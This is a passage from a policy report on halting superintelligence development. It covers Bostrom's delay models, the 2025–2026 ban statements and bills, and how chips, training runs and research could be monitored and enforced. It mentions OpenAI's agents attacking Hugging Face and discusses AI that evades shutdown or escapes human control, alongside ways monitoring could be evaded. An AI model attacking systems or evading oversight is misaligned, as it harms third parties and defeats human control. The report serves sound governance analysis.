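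Other remedies work outside the AI companies. Firms that make DNA to order can check each order against the genetic sequences of known pathogens and refuse suspicious ones. This could stop a weapon before it is built, even if the customer got help from a published model that nobody can recall. Governments can also pay for defensive technology such as vaccines, air filters and more secure software. Barnett and Scher trace a broad version of this approach, called defensive acceleration, to a 2023 essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

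None of these remedies requires governments to track the world's AI chips or ban research. They would also reduce some of the risk from existing models, which a halt on training would not address. It therefore makes sense for someone who gives little weight to loss of control to try them before supporting a halt.

Advocates of a halt reply that attack may outpace defense. Besides biological weapons, Scher and colleagues expect superintelligence to make new technologies possible, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one will be catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

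This argument requires only that at least one dangerous technology defeat defenders, which can be likely even if they would probably cope with each technology separately. Suppose AI leads to ten dangerous technologies, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being impossible to defend against. The chance that defenders can cope with all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, which leaves a 65 percent chance that at least one defeats them. These numbers are invented, and the chances may not be independent, since better tools could help defenders in several fields at once.

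The argument is strongest against the idea that society can adapt to superintelligence as it arrives. It is weaker as a reason to stop all frontier work now, because slower development would also give defenders more time. Someone who mainly fears misuse could favor slower development, DNA screening and tighter access, and support a halt only if those measures were falling behind.

For a pessimist, this combination leaves out the main problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were the developer's own, so vetting customers would not have stopped them. Screening DNA orders protects against only one of the many things a misaligned superintelligence might try.

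### The benefits a halt would postpone

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. Bostrom makes an unusually detailed argument about what people would lose by waiting for such benefits. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse aging.

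His simplest model considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, the average would rise to about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone as soon as it launches. Launching it now, as opposed to never, raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, 60 would replace 1,400 and the limit would fall to about 33 percent.

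Bostrom also asks how long people should delay a launch while safety research lowers the risk. His basic model assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. If the risk from launching is currently 20 percent, the 2.5 percent of people who die during a one-year wait lose an 80 percent chance of a very long life. The wait is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than about two percentage points (0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02).

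The best delay is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow research makes it nearly useless. In most cases the best delay is less than ten years. It is longer if people discount distant years of life or dislike risking the years they already have, and shorter if society gives priority to the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose and can't wait as long.

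The model's constant death rate probably makes these delays too short. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.8 percent of the world's eight billion people. That is a third of the model's rate, because real people mostly die in old age. Fewer people would therefore die during a few years' delay than the model implies.

Bostrom would also pause at a different time from Scher and colleagues. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so in many of his models the best policy is to move quickly until then and pause for months or a few years before wide use. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because they don't think anyone could reliably control it. Bostrom adds that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it.

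A cruder calculation shows how much the case for a long halt depends on the probability of extinction. A 10 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, about as many as the world now has in 13 years. Suppose a halt would remove that risk entirely, and a safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all ordinary deaths. Counting only people now alive, the halt would save lives on balance if it lasted less than about 13 years. If the risk were 90 percent, the halt could last until nine-tenths of the people now alive had died before it stopped saving lives on balance.

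This is awkward for Scher and colleagues, who argue from a 10 percent risk but want a halt that could last for decades. They can reasonably answer that superintelligence might not prevent almost every death. They can also count future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out of this paper. He notes that his 2003 work showed that, once future people count, even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely.

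Pessimists who expect almost certain death can answer Bostrom without appealing to future generations. In his timing model, never launching superintelligence is the best choice if the initial risk is extremely high and safety research barely reduces it. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the risk is that high with present methods, but they hope a very long halt would eventually make superintelligence safe.

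In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to how Bostrom frames the choice. He cares about future generations himself, and he argues that most people's preferences differ a good deal from the single-minded concern with their own well-being that Bostrom's models assume. He expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of being killed by AI they would accept for a chance to live a thousand years, and that they wouldn't offer even 1 percent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent. On the LessWrong page for *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter says the calculation has almost no relevance to policy, and a reply defends it as one part of a broader moral view. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not on its own support particular policies.

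The harm from waiting also depends on what people can still do during a halt. Bostrom points out that if narrower forms of AI, or ordinary medicine, greatly slowed aging, people could reasonably wait much longer. He estimates that if age-related decline fell by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year delay would carry about the same risk of death as a delay of less than ten years does now. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow narrow medical AI, so the harm depends partly on how much medical research could achieve with it, without more capable general models.

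## Who supports a ban, and for which reasons

If a halt addresses several dangers, people who fear different ones should be able to support it together. Since October 2025, many have jointly supported at least the part that would ban building superintelligence, though few have explained how they would make an unwilling country comply.

### A sentence with 65,000 signatures

The Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence* on October 22, 2025, and it had almost 65,000 signatures by the end of the month. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only if scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it.

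Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed the call for a superintelligence ban. So did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists the conservative commentator Glenn Beck, Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI.

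The demand's short preamble lists worries about economic obsolescence and disempowerment; the loss of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control; risks to national security; and possible human extinction. Most of the four dangers appear in some form. Extinction and the loss of control fit misalignment, lost liberties fit lock-in, and national security could cover both war and misuse. Economic obsolescence, in which nobody needs human work any more, fits none of the four, though it may be what some signatories care about most.

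We can't tell from a signature which of these worries a person has. Dastin (2025), reporting for Reuters, took Bannon's support as a possible sign of growing unease about AI on the populist right, but Bannon did not immediately reply to a request for comment. The list of names therefore supports only a modest version of the coverage argument, that people can agree on a prohibition without agreeing on the reason for it. The list isn't evidence that each signer compared a ban with other remedies for the danger they fear most, especially since such a short text is easy to agree with.

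A second coalition formed in March 2026 around the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which also demands a ban on superintelligence. The declaration calls for criminal accountability for AI companies as well. Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026) counts more than 40 organizations and 90 individuals behind it, including the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. An actors' union has good reasons to worry about AI that are unrelated to extinction, so the declaration's supporters seem to be making the same demand out of different fears.

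### Two bills and a third draft

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that summer, lawmakers in Britain and the United States introduced legislation for a ban. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on September 8. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence.

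The British bill's main stated reason for banning superintelligence is national security. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can neutralize or get around the human authorities. Because it is hard to test a system for that before it is built, the bill would also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to building one. Abroad, the bill relies on diplomacy and would require Britain to lead efforts toward an agreement prohibiting superintelligence everywhere.

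Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed on September 23 and 24 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which goes further. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026) reports that the bill would also outlaw owning or funding such a system, as well as building systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to evade shutdown, help design biological or nuclear weapons, or improve themselves.

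The American bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, roughly a thousand times the threshold for oversight in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. During the pause, nobody could train or modify these systems, and companies could not deploy any they had not yet released. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve companies that broke them.

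Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the sponsors' reasons for the bill. Casar cites both misuse and misalignment, warning that superintelligence could kill countless people if "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". Sanders adds that a handful of technology executives should not write their own rules. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls to keep anyone else from building superintelligence.

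Some employees of AI companies also support the bill, and their reasons differ too. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two of them. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, considers an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current course. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should take the gamble, which is a reason to support a ban even if catastrophe isn't the most likely outcome.

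The third text comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban. It wrote the British bill, advised on the American one, and has shown its own draft to congressional offices of both parties. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the draft would prohibit superintelligence but allow other AI development, including for defense. Miotti wants a ban to prevent extinction and to protect national sovereignty, because uncontrolled AI could overpower any government. Unlike the sponsors of the two bills, Miotti explicitly wants the United States and its allies to "prevent and deter" the development of superintelligence abroad, starting with agreements between pairs of countries.

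Which of these scopes a person prefers again depends on which dangers they rank highest. Someone who fears falling behind China's military could accept ControlAI's draft but would probably reject a pause on everything above 10²⁵ operations. Someone who fears biological weapons has more reason to prefer the bill by Sanders and Casar, because a model might help design a pathogen long before it became superintelligent.

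### What happened to the bills

More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government does not consider a ban the right approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for November 13. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said the bill would probably go little further, because bills from individual members rarely become law and this one lacked government support.

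The American bills were still in committee in November. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of one of the bills, urged her party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again in January 2027.

It would still be hard to win enough votes in Congress for a ban. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects Democrats to hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 seats in the House. A bill normally needs 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted for a ban, overriding a veto would also take 11 Republican senators and perhaps 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees better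 prospects for measures such as whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports and "kill switches" that let a company shut down its own AI.

### What voters have been asked

Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows down. He also reports that 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2 percent too slowly. He doesn't give the samples or the exact questions, so these results are hard to check.

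Even taken at face value, both results are about safety rules and speed. A person can want both without wanting a ban, as Amodei does with his proposal to pace the industry. Neither result shows whether Americans would accept foreign inspectors in their data centers, or would support sanctions or military strikes against a country that refused to stop. The Future of Life Institute released its own poll with the statement in 2025, and Transformer described the American public as broadly in agreement with the signatories. That result is closer to the question of a ban, but it comes from the organization campaigning for one. The institute also gives money to Transformer's publisher, as Transformer disclosed.

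Votes on data centers are even weaker evidence of support for a ban. In November 2026, American communities voted on about 45 data center measures and passed around 33 restrictive ones. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes those results mostly to worries about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure. These voters might welcome fewer data centers, but they were voting on data centers near their homes rather than on a halt to AI development.

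### Governments that refuse

The people who would have to negotiate a halt are much less interested. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. Days later, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

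In the first remark, Trump may have been endorsing AI in general rather than systems that surpass humans at everything, because he dislikes the word "artificial" and has told his administration to call all AI "super intelligence". His objection to international control is clearer. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. He also said there that AI has "some bad elements" that people must watch.

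People who fear the same danger can also support opposite policies. Sanders and Casar cite AI's ability to hack computers as a reason to stop. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, cites Chinese models used in cyberattacks as a reason for American companies to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Anthropic proposes a third policy, a draft law described in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI beyond human control, all of which worry supporters of a ban, but it would only let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of serious harm, such as killing or injuring more than 50 people.

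The United States and China held a first official dialogue on AI in September 2026, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, and then announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and China calls it AI. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments set the next round for November 27.

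The channel falls far short of a halt, since a government can report an accident without promising to stop anything. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, went slightly further when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the meeting included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Bessent said the understanding would not affect the competition between the two countries. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department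 had tightened China's access to advanced chips.

Xi also called for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", in the words of Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This principle is compatible with a ban on superintelligence, but also with building it once someone claims to know how to control it. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had adopted a declaration containing much the same principle.

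### Agreement on enforcement

RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a hostile article about the American bill, asks who would enforce a worldwide ban when the Senate has authority only over the United States. The question is fair, and supporters of a ban answer it in different ways.

Sobel's bill depends on other governments agreeing. Sanders and Casar add export controls, which can slow a country only while it needs foreign chips. Bessent says Chinese buyers are ordering few of the best Nvidia chips they can legally get because China is trying to build its own, though he thinks China is many years behind. Miotti's plan to deter other countries would need a penalty their leaders took seriously.

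The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2025 statement, has instead asked for measures that each government could take at home. In *Statement* (2026), its president, Anthony Aguirre, calls on every country to license AI companies, make them and their executives liable for serious harm, and halt the most dangerous work, especially on AI that improves itself. He also wants countries to close their markets to companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. Closing a market puts pressure on foreign companies that want customers there, but not on secret military projects, which have no customers.

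Scher and colleagues reject licensing, and Yudkowsky would support even bombing a rogue data center. Their positions and Aguirre's are all compatible with a prohibition on superintelligence, but they would give governments very different powers.

Supporters of a ban have so far not agreed on how to enforce it. They may do so later, since campaigners often settle on a goal before the means. But the people who signed the 2025 statement did not have to decide whether foreign inspectors could enter data centers in their own country, or whether to risk a war over a data center in another country. A nationalist and a supporter of international institutions can both sign a statement against superintelligence and then oppose each other when a government proposes a treaty with inspections.

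## How chips, training runs and research would be monitored

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would check how much computation goes into training a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also choose computation as the measure for a similar plan. They argue that tests of a model's abilities can't catch a danger nobody thought to test for. Computation is only a rough guide to danger, but inspectors can measure it and refuse permission for training before the model exists.

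### The limits on training

Two main limits in the draft divide training runs into three groups.

| Computation used in training | Rule | Time on sixteen H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed | Up to two weeks |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Two weeks to four years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | More than four years |

The times follow from the speed of the chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use half of that capacity. Sixteen of them would reach the lower limit in about two weeks:

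16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 million seconds, or 14.5 days

The upper limit is a hundred times higher, so reaching it would take them almost four years. Scher and colleagues get one week and two years because they assume that the chips calculate with less precise numbers, which doubles their speed.

Sixteen H100s, or other chips with the same total capacity, are also the most that anyone would be allowed to keep outside a monitored facility. Their owner could secretly pass the lower limit but would need years to reach the upper one. But a hundred such sets of chips working together could reach it in two weeks, so the draft treats chips networked to work together as one cluster, even if they are in different buildings.

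The upper limit is a little below the training compute of strong models from 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3 and 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues expect models below the limit to be safe with the training methods of mid-2025, and wanted some margin in case methods improved.

The limit on further training of existing models would be 10²³ FLOP. Without this limit, a developer could keep improving a published model.

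A developer whose training run needs approval would have to show officials all its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing at the site, and they could accept only techniques from an approved list. Officials could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

### Finding the chips that already exist

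Inspectors can't enforce these limits unless they know where the chips are. Under the draft, governments would order everyone with a cluster above the sixteen-chip limit to report it, then compare the reports with several years of sales records. They could also interview the technicians who build and cool data centers, offer to buy people's chips, or send police to pose as black-market dealers.

The largest data centers are easy to find. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and the heat. A data center inside a mountain, running on its own generators, would still be noticeable because of its fuel deliveries. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that generators for just 10,000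 advanced chips would burn about a tank truck of diesel a day.

Smaller clusters are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a cluster of 10,000 H100s, aren't sure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. In their timetable, governments would register clusters above 10,000 on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10, above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. But the treaty text gives each country 120 days to find and consolidate all of them. An honest government could miss that deadline, and its rivals would struggle to tell whether it was hiding clusters or had failed to find them.

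Most of the world's AI chips are in relatively few large facilities, so the first days of the search would cover most of them. But the rest could still be numerous enough to be dangerous. A country with a million H100s could declare 99 percent of them and hide the other 10,000, which would be enough to pass the upper limit in a little over two days. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so some chips may be missing from the official sales records.

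### Following new chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend focusing on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers. Developers are learning to train one model across many sites, so a cheating government may not need a data center large enough to attract attention. It would still need chips, which are made in very few places.

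Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced processors in these chips, and probably only two or three factories can make the type that most AI chips use. Two or three companies dominate the market for the specialized memory the chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to copy this supply chain.

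Monitors could therefore start at a handful of factories and follow each new chip until its buyer installs it in a declared facility. A factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members of the agreement could normally buy chips from one another, but sales of chipmaking machines would need special approval, because a chip is useful for a few years while a factory can supply a secret project for much longer. Countries outside the agreement normally couldn't buy chips or chipmaking machines from members.

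The method depends on the supply chain staying concentrated. China already makes some AI chips and wants to make more, so Chinese factories would have to accept the same monitoring as TSMC's. The draft would also ban research into better chip manufacturing, partly to prevent anyone from finding an easier way to make chips that monitors couldn't track.

Barnett and colleagues describe a simpler alternative, a worldwide stop to the production of AI chips. Rival governments could check this easily, because they would only have to confirm that factories weren't making them. Scher and colleagues prefer to let production continue under monitoring, since people could use the new chips to run existing AI models, but they admit that a ban would leave fewer opportunities for smuggling.

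### Moving the chips and checking what they do

Every cluster of more than sixteen H100s would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. Most large data centers would stay where they are. Owners of clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s could keep their chips, but would send them to a shared facility and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Governments would update their declarations every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction, so that nobody could report a chip broken and then secretly repair it.

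Inspectors would then have to tell permitted uses, mainly running existing models, from forbidden training. One physical difference they can use is that chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, while chips answering users' questions exchange far less. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow connection to anything else. A group could still produce text, but it would be nearly useless in a large training run spread over many groups. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology.

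Inspectors could also ask an operator to account for how its chips were used. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes one H100 about 560,000 hours. A data center with 10,000 of them has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the operator would have to account for about 92 percent of that time to show that too little was left for a forbidden run. But an operator could spread the run over a year. To rule that out, it would have to account for more than 99 percent of the year's chip-hours, and a larger data center would have to account for an even larger share.

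To check these accounts, inspectors could repeat some of the declared work and compare the results. They would need a computer that both sides trusted with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A secure processor beside each chip could also record what the chip does, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. A year later, Scher and colleagues hadn't seen much progress on such mechanisms and expected good ones to take another two to five years.

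Until then, the draft relies on inspectors and cameras inside the data centers. If inspectors couldn't verify what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. This makes the rule enforceable with today's technology, though a halt that began soon might leave a lot of expensive hardware idle. Military and intelligence data centers would be especially awkward to inspect, so the draft would give foreign inspectors less access to them in return for more automatic monitoring.

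### Why chip limits need limits on research

A limit on computation gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would eventually take less than 10²², and anyone could train it without permission. The requirement has to fall a hundredfold for this to happen, which takes a little over four years:

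3ᵗ = 100, so t = log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

If it fell sixfold each year, the same change would take about two and a half years. The upper limit would become less effective sooner. At the threefold rate, a developer could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 within that limit after 15 months.

Governments could keep lowering the limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest doing so whenever a model matches earlier ones with less computation, and the draft agreement provides for similar tests. But the number of chips that people may keep unmonitored would also have to fall. At the threefold rate, an allowance of sixteen H100s would shrink to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three, when governments would have to monitor powerful home computers too.

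Scher and colleagues don't know whether monitoring consumer computers is even possible, and they consider it morally undesirable. Barnett and colleagues list it among the measures for which nobody has a working prototype. For a halt that could last decades, the draft therefore has to prohibit the research that makes training cheaper.

A government that wanted to halt AI development for only two or three years might manage without a research ban if it set the limits low at the start and tightened them once or twice. The main risk is a sudden advance. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues also worry that different kinds of AI might need few specialized chips, which would make chip monitoring much less useful.

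### Watching the researchers

The draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips or ways of making them. Some of this work could continue under supervision. If officials prohibited a line of research completely, members would also have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching it.

The most important AI researchers may be few enough to monitor. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 named contributors to six leading models. Allowing for companies that don't name contributors, they estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know at least the basics of AI.

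American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who do closely related work, and would track where former researchers are employed. A fairly gentle precedent for this tracking is an international center, established in 1994, that found peaceful work for Soviet nuclear scientists so they wouldn't sell their skills. American and Chinese auditors would also work inside selected high-risk organizations, including former AI companies.

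Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and confidentiality agreements could not stop anyone from reporting a violation. Intelligence agencies would also continue their usual work, and members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites or similar means of monitoring.

If someone produced credible evidence about a suspicious site, the Executive Council that governs the agreement could order a challenge inspection. The country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search anyone who left. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

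These rules suit data centers better than research, because a researcher can delete code in minutes but nobody can empty a large data center unnoticed in a day. The Council must also approve inspections unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets its members request similar inspections, but none of them has ever done so.

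### What the 2026 study adds

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a research ban, and the evidence suggests that small experiments would be hard to detect. Peter Barnett studied the new methods behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 and found that developers needed less than the capacity of eight H100s to create about half of them. Anyone could legally keep 16 H100s unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size.

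But an idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one, and some of the most important advances show their full benefit only at scale. A secret group might therefore have to test its idea on a large cluster, where inspectors could notice it. Reviewers, or software that protects trade secrets, would search the code of every large training run for methods that nobody had published before the ban. Scher considers this one of the most useful checks. It would fail if the group had its own large secret data center, which Scher calls the hardest problem.

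Scher lists 28 measures. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work look best for finding secret projects, and governments could use both immediately. Governments might also pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For organizations that operate openly, Scher favors AI programs that read all their code and report only possible violations, though someone would have to make sure the programs couldn't be fooled and the organization had given them all its code.

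Other measures on the list are weaker or more intrusive. Lie detectors are unreliable, and a signed statement from five employees wouldn't stop a determined government. Monitoring software on researchers' computers, or secure offices that ban personal phones, might work better. But Scher warns that officials could misuse some of these powers for political repression.

A research ban could also work largely by discouraging people. Scher guesses that criminalizing this research would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If effort fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold improvement would take about 42 years instead of about four. That is probably too optimistic, since the people who continued might be unusually capable, have government backing, or use AI to do much of the work. Scher is also unsure how easy a ban would be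 to verify.

### When finished models are the danger

This monitoring mainly targets the creation of new models. Scher and colleagues warn that this is not enough once an existing model is dangerous or can automate AI research. Banning people from doing AI research would achieve little if they could have an existing model do it for them.

Checking how a model is used is harder than checking training. The connection limits that prevent a large training run are meant to let a model keep producing text, and that text might be a design for a better training method. Inspectors would have to know what people ask the model and what it answers. AI companies already use software to look for attempts to make biological weapons, and they could have it look for AI research too without much trouble. It would be harder to prove to a foreign government that the software covered every copy of the model and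 that users couldn't disguise their requests.

Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so a cluster too small for a forbidden training run might still be big enough for automated research. Scher thinks this kind of monitoring could give high confidence only if it covered nearly all the relevant clusters. Governments could instead lock monitored chips so that they run only approved models, but similar locks on films and software have a poor record, and chips that inspectors hadn't found would remain unlocked.

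The supply of human experts limits a secret project until AI can do most of the research. After that, the project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. It would have to steal the model if the developer hadn't published it, but Scher doubts that AI companies could keep such a model from a well-equipped foreign intelligence service.

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by themselves. By June 2026, Scher expected that AI would be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, when an agreement took effect. If Scher is right, inspectors would have to monitor the use of existing models from the first day of a halt.

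## Sanctions, sabotage and military force

Inspectors can discover a forbidden training run, but they can't end it if the host government refuses to cooperate. Other countries would then have to decide how far to go to stop it. Yudkowsky gave the best-known answer in TIME in March 2023.

### The airstrike sentence

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement seems to be building a large cluster of AI chips, governments should fear a war less than a violation of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that made large training runs less likely.

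Some readers took this as a call to bomb data centers in general, or even to use nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that he meant a conventional strike by governments on a project that defied an existing ban, and that the nuclear risk was that the other country might retaliate. He defends the sentence again in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), where he compares a treaty to tax law. Tax collection also ultimately depends on force, but people know the rules and can avoid the force by paying. He wants the force behind a halt to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

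Yudkowsky rejects violence by individuals partly because it would fail. If someone ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy the chips and hire the researchers. His language is still disputed. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira debates the engineer John Alioto, who argues that the TIME sentence is violent rhetoric and helped create the climate in which someone attacked Sam Altman's property. Shapira disagrees completely. Yudkowsky's own reading fits the text better, since he was writing about what states should do once a moratorium existed, though a policy that is lawful in form can still start a war.

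### What Article XII would allow

Article XII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let a member use sabotage, seizure or military strikes to stop a superintelligence project. These "Protective Actions" require credible evidence that someone is violating the treaty by working toward superintelligence, or is about to do so.

Under the draft's definitions, any unauthorized AI development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the suspect intends. A university that secretly trained a chatbot with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP would meet this definition, though any action against it would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

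Scher and colleagues intend force to be a last resort. Members would normally start with trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft sets no minimum time for these steps, and a member could skip them in an emergency or when time was short.

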